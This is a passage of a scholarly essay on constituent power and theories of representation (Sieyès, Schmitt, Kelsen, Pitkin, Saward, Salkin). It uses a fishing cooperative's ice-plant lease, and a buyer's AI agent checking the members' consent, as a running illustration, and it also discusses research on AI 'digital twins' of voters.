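Since 26 million people could not meet in one place, Sieyès proposed that they elect *extraordinary representatives* only to make a constitution. France's 40,000 parishes would form groups of 20 to 30 to choose the first deputies, and the provinces would then send representatives to the capital. Sieyès did not want these representatives to sit in the legislature they designed, in case they designed it to suit themselves. He thought anyone could call for such an assembly, including the king, but that the king had no right to decide its result.

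Sieyès applied the same reasoning to England, where George III had become insane in 1788. The opposition leader, Charles James Fox, held that the Prince of Wales automatically became regent, while the prime minister, William Pitt, wanted Parliament to decide. Sieyès thought both were wrong because no law covered the case and Parliament was incomplete without the king. He concluded that the nation would have to appoint extraordinary representatives.

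France did not follow his plan either. On 17 June 1789 the commoners' deputies, Sieyès among them, declared themselves the National Assembly, and they later wrote a constitution. Their voters had sent them to the Estates-General with instructions that the Assembly soon set aside. Sieyès accepted that a nation could also authorize its ordinary representatives to write a constitution, but these deputies had largely assumed that authority themselves.

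### A nation that needs a spokesman

Hobbes thought a multitude became one party only through its representative. Sieyès's nation exists before anyone represents it, but someone still has to announce its decisions. The conservative writer Joseph de Maistre mocked the people as a sovereign that cannot exercise its sovereignty. Loughlin, in *The Concept of Constituent Power*, notes that Sieyès had already accepted that the people act only through representatives. The nation's power over its officeholders therefore seems to depend on people who hold something much like an office.

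Kalyvas (2013), in *Constituent Power*, finds the same tension in Sieyès and describes how later rulers exploited it. On becoming emperor in 1804, Napoleon declared, "I am the constituent power." His nephew Louis-Napoléon turned the idea into plebiscites organized from above. A chair who asks members a question of the chair's own choosing and then announces that "the members have spoken" is doing something similar on a small scale.

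The French statesman François Guizot drew the opposite lesson. In 1842 he told the deputies that it was insane to imagine a second, extraordinary power beside the ordinary constitutional ones, and that any power beyond the constitutional ones was usurpation and revolution. His position gives a new Napoleon less opportunity, but it also lets officeholders judge the extent of their own powers, as Sieyès had feared.

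### Four later views of the power

The German jurist Carl Schmitt described constituent power in the 1920s as a political will that decides what kind of state a people will live in. In his account, no law limits this will, and it does not disappear once a constitution is in force. The people can express it by acclamation or plebiscite, but Schmitt thought they could only answer a question that somebody else framed. Verdugo (2023) argues in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?* that Schmitt misread Sieyès, who had accepted that natural law limits constituent power and wanted an elected assembly.

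Many democrats nevertheless accept Schmitt's conclusion that officials who use an amendment procedure to overturn a constitution's basic principles usurp the people's power, however large their majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he used this argument before 1933 to oppose a Nazi seizure of power in legal form. After the seizure, he became a legal adviser to the Nazis and treated it as a genuine exercise of constituent power. His theory gave him little basis for denying this, because a regime can easily claim to have expressed the people's will if that will needs no procedure.

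Legal positivists, who study law as a system of enacted rules, find no such power in the law. For the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, a rule is valid only if a higher rule authorizes it. The chair's power rests on the articles, the articles on a statute, and the statute on the national constitution. No higher rule authorizes the first constitution, so Kelsen held that lawyers must assume its authority and leave the question of who made it to politics. Kelsen's account would be enough for most of an agent's checks, but Loughlin objects that it ignores the political conditions on which every legal order depends.

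Rubinelli, in a history also called *Constituent Power*, doubts that the concept has one correct meaning. She argues that thinkers used it at particular moments to offer an alternative to the prevailing ideas of sovereignty. People still invoke it to justify things as different as constitutional courts and the overthrow of the whole constitution.

Patberg (2020), in *Dealing with a Complex Family Tree*, replies that a varied history does not make every version of a concept equally valid. He thinks separating constituent from constituted powers is clearly useful because it stops institutions from deciding how much power they have. His reply seems right, since theorists can defend one use of a concept with arguments that do not depend on who used it first.

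In *Extinguishing the Burning Embers* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), Peter Niesen disputes Rubinelli's view that, for Sieyès, the people use up their direct power when they authorize a constitutional assembly and afterwards only elect legislators. Niesen points out that, in Sieyès's own text, the nation can never lose its right to change its constitution. On his reading, a cooperative's founders likewise could not use up later members' right to revise its rules.

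Kalyvas defends a democratic version of constituent power. He contrasts it with sovereignty understood as a ruler's power to command, and objects to imposing a political order on people who had no part in making it. In his phrase, democracy "begins democratically". His version gives ordinary people a stronger claim than a plebiscite on a leader's finished text would, but it also requires someone to decide who the people are.

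### Who gets to vote on who the people are?

Suppose the cooperative's founders had wanted everyone who depended on the harbour to vote on who could be a member. They would first have had to decide whether deckhands, fish buyers and the skippers' families counted as depending on it. They could have put that question to a vote, but only after deciding who could vote on it.

A people making its first constitution has the same problem. Somebody must draw up a list of voters before the people can authorize anyone to do so. Jean-Jacques Rousseau noticed a related paradox, that before the founding people would already have to be what only the founding could make them. France's 1791 constitution limited voting to men who paid enough tax, and its 1793 constitution extended the vote to almost all adult men. Neither let women vote. "The will of the nation" could have differed depending on which rules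 were used.

Schmitt answered that a people exists as a political unit before it makes a constitution, because its members share an identity that separates them from outsiders. Yet he also thought a dictatorship might be needed to create that identity where it was missing. This makes it hard to treat the people as the source of the dictator's authority.

Hans Lindahl, whose work Loughlin develops, accepts that someone has to seize the initiative and speak for a "we" that does not fully exist yet. The founding act helps create the people in whose name the founder acts. This plausibly describes how many countries began, but later acceptance cannot show that the first speaker had authority at the time, and it may hide the objections of people who never wanted to join.

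Andrew Arato favours making a constitution in stages and rejects the idea of a single founding moment. Different groups negotiate at round tables under agreed procedures, and no single body claims to be the whole people. Scholars use this model to explain South Africa's transition from apartheid. Somebody still has to choose who takes part in the first negotiations, but a later stage can correct a bad choice.

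Doyle (2019), in *Populist constitutionalism and constituent power*, argues that constitutional law can help form a people, and that a constitution adopted for a people must broadly serve their interests. The second claim lets someone criticize a constitution without first proving that the right people voted for it. But serving people's interests does not provide the missing consent, since a constitution can serve them well even if nobody asked them.

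### Three ways to find out what the people want

A referendum puts the question directly to voters, but officials choose the question and decide who may vote. Verdugo adds that voters can only say yes or no, that majorities shift from issue to issue, and that later generations have no say. He concludes that a referendum can at best give symbolic and incomplete approval. In *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021), Joel Colón-Ríos agrees that a referendum is part of the constituted order. But he thinks it can express the constituent will on the rare occasions when people use it to change a constitution or authorize a new one.

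An elected convention can debate and compromise, which makes it closer to what Sieyès wanted. Verdugo points out that countries usually write constitutions in a crisis, when their parties and electoral institutions are working poorly, so a convention may represent people badly. He asks why anyone should replace the whole constitution if those institutions are working well. He also cites Mila Versteeg's work on 90 countries, which found that constitutions differ substantially from public opinion on subjects like reproductive rights and gender equality.

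Courts can protect an earlier constitutional decision from officeholders. In the leading example, *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), India's Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not alter its "basic structure". The reasoning resembles Sieyès's, since Parliament's power to amend the constitution came from the constitution itself.

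The court soon applied the doctrine. In 1975, while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was appealing a judgment that had voided her election, Parliament passed an amendment with a clause putting her election beyond the reach of the courts. The Supreme Court struck down the clause but upheld her election on other grounds.

Judges are officeholders too, however, and India's constitution does not list the features that make up its basic structure. Schmitt thought that a court deciding such questions would itself usurp the people's power. Pasquale Pasquino, in his contribution to Colón-Ríos and colleagues, replies that no founders can foresee every question. He therefore gives courts a "derivative" constituent power to fill gaps and interpret principles, provided they remain independent. This power is easier to accept when a court interprets an unclear provision than when it annuls an amendment that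 an elected parliament clearly chose. Even a court that protects the founders' decision cannot show that today's citizens still agree with it.

### Chile's two rejected drafts

Chile combined referendums with an elected convention. In October 2020, a year after mass protests began, 78% of voters chose to replace the 1980 constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In the same vote, 79% chose to have the new one written by a convention whose members were all elected for the purpose. Voters elected its 155 members in May 2021, and the convention approved each article by a two-thirds majority. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected its draft.

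In the country's second attempt, experts appointed by Congress wrote a draft, and an elected council with a large right-wing majority revised it. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected the revised draft, which left the 1980 constitution in force with its many amendments.

The first reversal may have happened partly because different people voted. Voting was voluntary in 2020, and about half the electorate took part. It was compulsory in 2022, when turnout was about 86%. About 7.9 million people rejected the first draft, more than had voted at all in 2020.

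But voters could also have disliked both drafts and still wanted to replace the constitution, just as a board can have a majority against every lease on offer. The two rejections therefore do not show that voters supported the 1980 constitution.

On either explanation, the convention had a mandate to write a draft but no power to accept it on Chile's behalf. An investor who in July 2022 treated the convention's two-thirds majorities as the country's consent would have been mistaken, and voters rejected the draft that September.

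### Changing the cooperative's voting rule

The chair and the board hold constituted powers, so by Sieyès's rule neither can change how members vote, however freely they may run the business. The members could appoint someone to draft a new rule, but that would not authorize the drafter to adopt it.

A new voting rule can also be much harder to undo than a ten-year lease, which at least ends after ten years. Suppose 160 of the 300 members own large boats, and the rule would give each of them two votes. At present they need 40 small-boat owners to vote with them to reach two-thirds at a full meeting. Under the new rule they would have 320 of the 460 votes, almost 70%, and could change the articles again without the support of any of the other 140 members.

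The buyer's agent should therefore look for a vote by the members themselves, held under the old rule, on the exact wording of the new one. It should be especially careful if the cooperative uses a meeting of elected representatives, because by Sieyès's test they could not change the terms of their own election unless the members had chosen them for that purpose.

The comparison with a nation soon fails because a cooperative is subject to a legislature and courts. Sieyès held that a nation could act by any procedure, but 200 members who gather on the quay and cheer for new articles have not adopted them. Kelsen's chain of rules fits a cooperative better, since an outsider can trace the authority of the articles back to the statute. A court can also settle a dispute between the board and the members, which removes Sieyès's worry that the parties to a constitutional dispute would have to judge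 it themselves.

Membership is also clearer, because the register shows who can vote, although deckhands may still ask why they are not on it. Members chose to join, whereas most citizens were born into their state. That choice counts for less, however, if leaving the cooperative would mean giving up fishing.

Sieyès is a poor guide to how large the majority should be. He identified the common will with the majority's opinion, and compared giving a minority the larger share of that will to claiming that two and two make five. That standard makes a two-thirds rule hard to defend, because such a rule lets 101 members block a change that 199 want. A defender can reply that blocking a change differs from imposing one, and that people may have joined the cooperative partly because its rules were hard to change.

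His principle also covers only half of request (c). It determines who may change the body's rules, but it does not protect one member's property from a majority that follows them. To decide about the catch shares, the agent would still need the medieval test of whether a matter touches the members as individuals.

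## What appointment leaves out: Pitkin's four kinds of representation

If the cooperative's members vote under the old rule for the exact wording of a new one, the buyer's agent has good evidence that the rule has changed. The agent still can't tell whether the people who drafted the change looked after the 140 members without large boats, or even spoke to them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin tried to explain how someone can hold an office properly and still represent people badly.

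### One word, several uses

Pitkin studied how people ordinarily use the word "represent". A lawyer represents a client, a flag represents a country and a sample represents a population. Each makes something absent present, but in a different sense. She compared the concept to a complicated structure in a dark enclosure, and said that earlier theorists had each taken a flash photograph from one side and treated it as a picture of the whole.

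*Formal representation* concerns how representatives get their position and how others hold them to account. *Descriptive representation* concerns whether they resemble the people they represent, and *symbolic representation* concerns whether those people accept them as an emblem. *Substantive representation* concerns what representatives do for the people they represent.

Pitkin thought that many arguments about representatives come from applying the standard for one kind of representation to another. A member who complains that the chair "doesn't represent us" may mean that the chair rigged the election, owns a different kind of boat from most members, embarrasses them in public or negotiated a bad lease, and a recount would settle only the first complaint.

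The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Pitkin never explains how the four kinds of representation fit together. She sometimes treats them as parts of one structure and sometimes stresses that they can require opposite things of the same person.

### Her case against Hobbes

Hobbes is Pitkin's main example of a theorist who saw only the formal side of representation. Pitkin (1964), in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, calls Hobbes's definition "peculiar" and "one-sided". Hobbes's representative receives a right and uses it freely, while the represented are bound by the result and responsible for it. Under this definition, nobody can say that a representative is doing the job badly.

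Pitkin noticed that the word "representative" misleads readers. Undergraduates who learned that Hobbes called the sovereign a representative often concluded that the sovereign had to consult his subjects' wishes and pursue their interest. The word usually implies both, but Hobbes's definition requires neither.

The duties that Skinner stresses come from the law of nature and the purpose of the office. A sovereign who neglects them is still the subjects' representative, so these duties do not supply the missing standard.

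Pitkin also rejected a more generous reading of Hobbes by the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who held that even a tyrant who keeps order truly represents the people, because everyone wants order. She replied that if this were Hobbes's view, he would not need authorization at all, because an efficient usurper would represent people just as well as someone they had appointed.

Pitkin did credit Hobbes with explaining how one person's decision can commit another. Howard Warrender, a leading interpreter, thought that authorization only protected the sovereign from his subjects' complaints. Pitkin thought that subjects agree not to judge the sovereign and also agree to let him judge for them. Similarly, a buyer needs the cooperative's members to have let the chair or the board decide about the plant.

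Hobbes does think about what a representative is for when he recommends an open assembly for trading companies, because each investor has joined for private gain and should know what is happening to his money. Pitkin thinks this suggests that Hobbes's preference for a monarch in the state rests on an idea of the public interest. By the same reasoning, a cooperative in which members with large boats want different things from members with small boats should probably leave less to its chair than one whose members all want the same thing.

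Mónica Brito Vieira, a historian of political thought, argues that Pitkin underrated Hobbes. In *The Elements of Representation in Hobbes* (2009), she presents representation in Hobbes as an active work of imagination that helps create political reality rather than merely copying it. Her *Représentation et persona ficta* (2021) argues that Hobbes's state presupposes representation, not authorization, and that Pitkin tied the two too closely. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bear?*, she adds that Pitkin developed her own democratic view partly in opposition to the performative side of representation in Hobbes.

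This is plausible as a reading of Hobbes, who held that a multitude becomes one person only through its representative. But it doesn't answer Pitkin's complaint about standards. Even if the chair makes 300 fishermen one party by speaking for them, they still need some basis for saying that the chair speaks for them badly. Fleming's comparison with an actor who plays Robin Hood badly offers one, which is whether the audience finds the performance plausible. But a chair could meet that standard and still sign a lease that is terrible for the fishermen.

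### Getting the job and losing it

Formal representation covers authorization, which puts a representative in place, and accountability, which lets others demand an explanation or impose a penalty. For Pitkin, either can exist without the representative behaving well. A chair who must stand for re-election in March is accountable all year, even while doing the job badly.

Pitkin gave accountability much less attention than the other views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she never examined its different meanings. Mansbridge later separated accountability as punishment from accountability as giving an account, and divided the latter into two kinds. In *narrative* accountability, the representative gives a one-way explanation of a decision, as in a US Supreme Court opinion. In *deliberative* accountability, both sides ask and answer questions to find out whether they still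 agree.

If a chair takes questions while the terms of a ten-year lease are still open, the members have a chance to change it. That is worth much more to them than a published explanation of the chair's reasons. Once the chair has signed, the members can still get an explanation or a new chair, but probably not a different lease.

Outsiders can also hold a chair to account. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven mechanisms that constrain international organizations, including courts, funders, markets, peers and fear of a bad reputation. Some of these would work on a cooperative. The chair may worry more about a bank that has lent the cooperative money than about the next election. But the bank wants its loan back and has no reason to care which boats get ice, so a chair who is careful to please the bank may be more willing to sign away the plant.

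Elections can also meet formal requirements without giving members much control. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe "competitive authoritarian" governments that hold regular elections, generally without massive fraud, but abuse state resources and deny their opponents adequate media coverage. A chair who writes the newsletter and keeps the only list of members' phone numbers has similar advantages, which an agent would miss if it checked only the vote count.

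### Does it help to have someone like you in office?

Advocates of descriptive representation want an assembly to have the same makeup as the people it represents. Pitkin objected that resembling people isn't an action, and people can hold representatives to account only for what they do. A small-boat owner on the board may also vote with the large-boat skippers because she owes one of them money.

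Likeness could still affect decisions, and a reform in India gave researchers an unusually good way to test this. In the 1990s a constitutional amendment required the states to reserve a third of the posts of village council head for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people across several villages and manages services such as drinking water and roads. Officials ranked the councils in a district by an old serial number and reserved every third one, starting with the first. At the next election they started with the second. Because chance decided which councils had to elect a woman, later differences between reserved and unreserved councils probably came from the reservation.

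In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) collected data on 265 councils in two districts, one in West Bengal and one in Rajasthan. Women headed all the reserved councils, but only 6.5% of the others in West Bengal and 1.7% in Rajasthan. To estimate what men and women wanted, the researchers looked at the formal requests each had brought to the council.

| State | What women raised more often than men | What women raised less often | Investment in councils reserved for women |
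|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal | Drinking water and roads | | More in water, more in roads |
| Rajasthan | Drinking water | Roads | More in water, less in roads |

The result for roads is the most persuasive. Under female heads, spending on roads rose in the state where women had asked for roads more often than men, and fell in the state where they had asked less often. If female heads had simply built more of everything, or had a general taste for roads, spending on roads would have risen in both states.

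In further tests, Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no evidence that the new heads acted differently because they were inexperienced, came from poorer backgrounds or had less hope of re-election. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of policies against poverty, adds in a summary that the female heads were no more responsive to women's requests than to men's. They served women better because their own preferences were closer to women's. In Mansbridge's terms they were gyroscopic representatives, acting on convictions they happened to share with other women.

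The study concerned the head of the council, and an ordinary seat may not have the same effect. The head had no veto but was the only member with a full-time appointment. West Bengal had already reserved a third of ordinary seats for women in 1993, yet only 196 of its 3,324 councils then had a female head, and the reform was widely seen as a disappointment. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi distinguishes attending a decision, having a voice in it and having a vote on it. A small-boat owner who sits on the board and never speaks gives the other small-boat owners attendance and perhaps a vote, but no voice.

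Mansbridge tried to say when likeness is worth its costs in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). Her answer was a "contingent 'yes'", and she described four situations that favour it:

- The group distrusts outsiders, so its members speak more openly to one of their own.
- Its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet turned them into clear demands or party positions. A representative with the same experience is more likely to see what a new proposal would do to the group.
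- Others have long treated the group as unfit to rule, and seeing its members in office helps to change that.
- Past discrimination has made the group doubt that the institution is legitimate.

Likeness improves what representatives do for the group in the first two situations, while in the other two the benefit comes more from their presence. Mansbridge also thought that choosing representatives by likeness could encourage the belief that all women or all Black people share an essential nature, and could make voters less strict with representatives who resemble them.

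These conditions give the cooperative a reason to want a small-boat owner on the board. Suppose the lease gives the buyer first claim to the ice in August, when the small boats need it most. Their owners have never demanded it, because until now nobody has threatened to take it away. A director with a small boat would probably notice the clause at once. She would have less to add about the rent, since every member wants it to be high.

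### What makes people accept a decision

In symbolic representation, a leader can stand for people because they accept him as doing so, just as a flag stands for a country because people treat it that way. Pitkin worried that this acceptance can have almost any cause, including ceremony, habit and fear. She discussed fascist theories in which the leader shapes his followers to fit his will, so that they accept whatever he does.

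Arnesen and Peters's *The Legitimacy of Representation* (2017) reports a survey experiment in Norway on how much people's willingness to accept a decision depends on who the decision-makers are, how they got the job and what they decide. People were more willing to accept decisions from a group of people like themselves and from people chosen for their expertise. An unfavourable decision also reduced acceptance less when the decision-makers were like them. When asked directly, traditionally less advantaged groups tended to value likeness more than others did.

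The softening effect could help or harm the members. A small-boat owner who explains why the fleet needs new compressors may persuade others to accept a necessary sacrifice. But a chair who wants the August clause could send her to present it, knowing the small-boat owners will take it better from her.

Esaiasson and co-authors at the University of Gothenburg found that citizens reward politicians for responsiveness when they believe the politicians paid attention to their views. Listening and explaining worked better than following majority opinion. So a chair who listens to members at six meetings and then signs the lease he wanted from the start might win more acceptance than one who quietly does what most members want. But people who did not get the policy they wanted found it hard to accept that politicians had responded to them at all.

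Both studies concern how people react to decisions others make. A member who would put up with the lease has not agreed to it, so an agent can't treat a lack of complaints as consent.

### Interests and wishes

Pitkin's own account starts by objecting to the idea that a representative should imitate the people she represents. Suppose a woman goes to a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. If she did what Jones would do, she would give up and probably choose badly, which would hardly be representing him well. Imitation makes even less sense for a whole constituency, since nobody can bargain as if she were several hundred thousand people.

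That leaves the wishes and welfare of the people represented. Pitkin's definition combines the two, and this was also her answer to the dispute over whether representatives should act as delegates or trustees. She requires a representative who is persistently at odds with people's wishes to have a good reason based on their interest, and to explain why what they want would not serve it.

This rules out some excuses for ignoring the 170 members who wanted a shorter lease. "I had already promised the buyer" is the wrong kind of reason, even if it is true, while "You would have had no ice by the sixth year" is the right kind.

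The definition is harder to apply when people disagree about what the interest is. Some theorists identify people's interests with their expressed preferences, which makes it hard to say that their wishes ever conflict with their interest. Others use objective standards, but the person applying them will usually be the representative whose conduct is in question. Pitkin did not claim to settle such cases. She thought the meaning of representation set only outer limits, and that people's positions within those limits would depend on their views about politics and human nature.

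She also thought that political representation belongs to a whole system more than to any one person's acts. A parliament can respond to the public over the years even if many of its members misjudge particular votes. An outsider can check parts of this system in the cooperative, such as how much notice members get of a meeting, whether they can see the accounts, and whether anyone has ever lost an election there. These checks would show whether members had a fair chance to object to the lease, but not whether the lease is good for them.

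### The chair's yes under four tests

Suppose the board's minutes authorize the chair to lease out the ice plant for up to ten years, and the chair signs the lease with the August clause. The chair must stand for re-election in two years. Like 160 of the 300 members, the chair owns a large boat, and most members have admired the chair since a rescue at sea. The chair did not tell the small-boat owners about the clause.

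| Kind | What to ask | Result for this lease | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Did the chair have authority, and can members remove the chair? | Yes to both | A bad bargain within the rules |
| Descriptive | Does the chair resemble the members? | Yes for 160, no for 140 | Someone who resembles members and votes against them |
| Symbolic | Do members accept the chair as their emblem? | Most do | Affection that has nothing to do with ice |
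| Substantive | Does the lease serve the members, and did the chair respond to their wishes? | Not for the small-boat owners, unless the chair can justify the clause | A good bargain by someone with no authority |

The buyer has a valid lease because of the first row. The small-boat owners can demand an explanation and vote against the chair in two years, but the buyer gets the ice in the meantime. Conversely, if a retired skipper with no position negotiated a much better lease, he would have served the members well, but the lease would not bind them until someone with authority approved it.

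Hobbes's rules and Pitkin's criticism are therefore compatible. His definition helps to decide whether the members must honor the lease, while hers helps to decide whether they have a legitimate grievance about it. It would be a mistake to use either one to settle the other question, for instance by telling the small-boat owners that they have no complaint because they elected the chair.

### Digital twins

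A computer model can resemble a member in some ways that no chair could. In politics, a *digital twin* is an AI model built to predict what a particular person or organization would choose. It is close to pure descriptive representation, because it needs no appointment and people judge it by how well it matches the original.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested twins of 267 Brazilians who took part in an online experiment during the 2022 presidential election. The participants had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They were real people, unlike the invented voters in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, so their answers could be compared with the predictions.

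The study trained six language models, all now several generations old, on the choices of half the participants. Each model then predicted the other half's choices from personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The most accurate model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three others were right about 70% of the time.

The models had learned more than party loyalty. In 21 of 24 comparisons, they did better than a simple rule that people on the left choose Lula's policies and people on the right choose Bolsonaro's. They also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule is no help.

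All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and more accurate for college-educated participants than for the rest. Swapping the order of two policies could also change a model's answer, and in some cases the answers were consistent less than 70% of the time. Gudiño-Rosero judged that such models were not ready for full use in a democracy. Newer models with more information about each person would probably do better.

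How errors are distributed can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose 140 members of the cooperative favour the lease and 160 oppose it, and a set of twins predicts 270 of the 300 correctly. If the 30 wrong predictions are all for small-boat owners who oppose the lease, the twins predict a vote of 170 to 130 in favour, which is the wrong outcome even though they are right about 90% of the members.

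Twins look more useful for estimating opinion across a group. In the Brazilian data, the preferences of a random 5% of participants accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. A chair with time to telephone only 15 of 300 members might learn something about the rest in this way.

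Gudiño-Rosero also built AI twins of Swiss political parties, giving each lawmaker's records from 2003 to 2023 to a separate agent. The agents for each party then deliberated about twelve proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Their joint statements often covered more of the views inside a party than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre.

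A party may leave a view out of its official statement because the people who held it lost the internal vote, so a fuller account of the party's opinions does not necessarily state its position better. The twin might be a good source on what the party's lawmakers think, but a commitment has to come from the party itself.

Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains the difference by distinguishing acting for someone from portraying someone. Acting for someone involves a representative and the person represented, while portraying someone also involves what the person is portrayed *as*. A twin that predicts a yes portrays a member as willing to accept the lease, but it has not accepted anything for her.

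Better predictions would not change this, because asking a member also gives her a chance to set conditions or to refuse for no reason. Predicting what someone would want is appropriate when nobody can ask them, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient, but the cooperative's members can be reached by phone.

The case is different if a member appoints the software herself. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each proposed law. The owner would decide how much freedom the agent had and could step in on particular matters. Under Hobbes's rules, a vote within those limits would be the owner's own act, even if the agent had misjudged what she wanted. If the buyer built an identical agent from her social media posts, its yes vote would only be a forecast of how she would vote.

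Appointment does not require likeness either. An "AI Mayor" stood for election in Tama City, near Tokyo, and received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. If it had won, it would have had a claim to formal representation even if it resembled no one in the city, whereas accuracy alone does not give a twin that claim.

Lavi recognizes that personal voting agents could threaten the secrecy of the vote, and that politicians would have to set up a system that took away much of their own power. Lavi also notes that the agents would depend on digital media for information, so someone could manipulate many of them at once. If 200 members' agents all relied on the same false notice about the cost of new compressors, that notice could swing 200 votes before any member had read it.

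## Spokespeople nobody appointed, and the part played by the listener

The buyer's agent is more likely to hear what the members want from a person than from a digital twin, and that person may hold no office. Suppose the board is slow to reply, so the agent calls a popular skipper. She has never stood for election, but many people at the harbour ask her for advice. She tells the agent that the members agree to the ten-year lease of the ice plant.

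Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, calls such people *informal political representatives*. Her examples range from Martin Luther King to the neighbour who is free on the night of the council meeting. Informal representatives often speak for people whom elected representatives neglect. The cooperative's deckhands, for instance, have no vote, so an outspoken skipper may be the only person who mentions them to the board.

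A theory that starts from appointment explains little about a spokesperson nobody appointed. Andrew Rehfeld, Michael Saward and Wendy Salkin all give listeners a large role in their accounts.

### The audience's own rule

Rehfeld proposed a general theory of representation in 2006. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. The audience decides by a *rule of recognition*, which settles who may choose the representative, how they choose and whom they may choose from. A bank, for example, might require the cooperative's directors to elect one of themselves by majority vote. The relevant audience depends on what the representative is there to do. For a lease it would include the buyer, and for the harbour festival it would be the crowd.

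The rule need not be just. If the member states of the United Nations seat an envoy sent by a general who has seized power, the envoy represents that country. This lets a critic say that the envoy represents the country but should not, though it sounds too favorable to the general.

Whether the skipper represents the members therefore depends on the buyer's rule for recognizing a representative. She doesn't represent them if the buyer deals only with people whom a board has authorized, however popular she is, but she does if buyers in this harbour have always settled with whichever skipper the others defer to. Rehfeld's theory gives no reason to prefer either rule, so when a buyer has low standards, many people will count as representatives.

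### Representation as a claim

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, treats representation as an ongoing series of claims that people make and others accept, dispute or ignore. In each claim, a *maker* tells an *audience* that a *subject* stands for an *object*, which is a depiction of some real *referent*.

The skipper is the maker when she tells the agent that the members agree, and she is also the subject, because she presents herself as their spokesperson. The object is the membership as she describes it, 300 people who want the rent. The referent is the 300 actual people, some of whom may not want it. The audience is the agent and any members who hear about the call.

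Saward separates the object from the referent because every portrait is selective. A politician's picture of a constituency is not the constituency itself, just as a Rembrandt self-portrait is not Rembrandt. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and much of the public did not accept the portrait. Saward thinks Pitkin overlooked this portrayal because she took the represented as given. He makes the same complaint about the delegate-trustee debate, since both sides assume that the represented have interests a representative can simply know.

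The maker and the subject of a claim can also be different people. If the buyer's manager tells the agent, "Talk to her, she speaks for the boats," the buyer has made the claim, and the skipper may never learn of it.

People can "read back" a claim made about them by asking, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they have to hear the claim first, and the other 299 members can't hear a private call. Saward also suggests that people make a claim openly when it is new or controversial, and leave it implicit when a familiar institution supports it. The skipper has to say that she speaks for the members, while the chair only has to sign on the cooperative's letterhead. A listener will therefore tend to question the skipper more closely than the chair, even when the chair is the one exceeding a mandate.

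Saward concludes that nobody can ever fully make good on a claim to represent others, and that in a sense only such claims and people's responses to them exist. That seems too strong when a cooperative's chair signs a lease. Members can keep arguing about whether the chair understands them, but a court can find that the board authorized the chair to sign, which settles that the cooperative is bound.

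The 2006 article mainly describes how claims work. Saward's 2010 book of the same title added a standard for judging them, which Saward sums up in *Making Representations* as acceptance by an appropriate constituency under certain conditions. Wilker, in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, points out that the audience for a claim may be the group spoken for, the whole constituency or the people making the decision. The buyer belongs only to the last of these, so its acceptance may give the skipper a lot of influence over the deal, but by Saward's standard it gives her no legitimacy.

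### Drafted into the role

Salkin holds that a person can become a group's representative without claiming to be one, because the audience confers the role. The audience can do this by attributing her words to the group, treating her as a credible source on what the group wants, relying on her word to find that out, or inviting her to stand in for the group when its interests are at stake.

*The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin 2021) gives the example of Ambor, a student in a seminar with 14 white classmates. When the discussion turns to growing up Black in the United States, they all look at her, though they know she grew up in Jamaica. Salkin says they have made a bad mistake but have still made Ambor a representative, because what she says next will shape what they believe about Black American students. Salkin calls this *conscription*. It covers people who do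 not know they have the role as well as people who do not want it, such as the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, who said of his standing as a spokesman for Black America, "I didn't ask for a crown."

The agent could conscript the skipper in the same way. Suppose it asks her only what people in the harbour think of the lease, and she says, "Everyone's fine with it." If the agent then records "members agree", it treats her casual remark as a statement on behalf of 299 other people. The agent now regards her as their representative, though the bank and everyone else do not, and she doesn't know it.

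Salkin's 2021 article required an audience to believe sincerely that the speaker represents the group, so counting a computer program as an audience would raise the question of whether it believes anything. The 2024 book instead defines the role by how an audience treats the speaker. On that definition, a program that acts on the speaker's words as the members' words has conferred the role, regardless of what happens inside it.

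### What the listener owes

Since the listener helps to create the representative, Salkin gives the listener duties too. Before treating someone as a group's voice, an audience should have concluded that:

- it is reasonable to think the speaker knows enough;
- the speaker is willing;
- the group has authorized the speaker, or would;
- there is no presumption against treating this person as its voice, or the audience has good grounds for setting the presumption aside.

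The last condition is for cases like Ambor's, where members of a dominant group assume that any member of a subordinated group can speak for the whole group.

Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet. The skipper who made the casual remark probably knows a lot about the harbour, but she has not agreed to speak for it. The words "or would" can also be read broadly, so a buyer who wants the plant will find it easy to believe that the members would have authorized whoever says yes.

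A listener also can't safely rely on another listener's judgment, because it may repeat the other's mistake. If the agent puts its note in a shared database, the bank's agent could rely on the note, and the insurer's agent could rely on the bank. One phone call would then lead three organizations to treat the skipper as the members' spokesperson.

A listener who has found one spokesperson may also stop looking for others. The journalist George Monbiot argued that world leaders treated the singer Bono as the representative of the poor and so did not invite the poor to speak. The small-boat owners could lose their chance to be heard in the same way if the agent decides that it has already spoken to the members.

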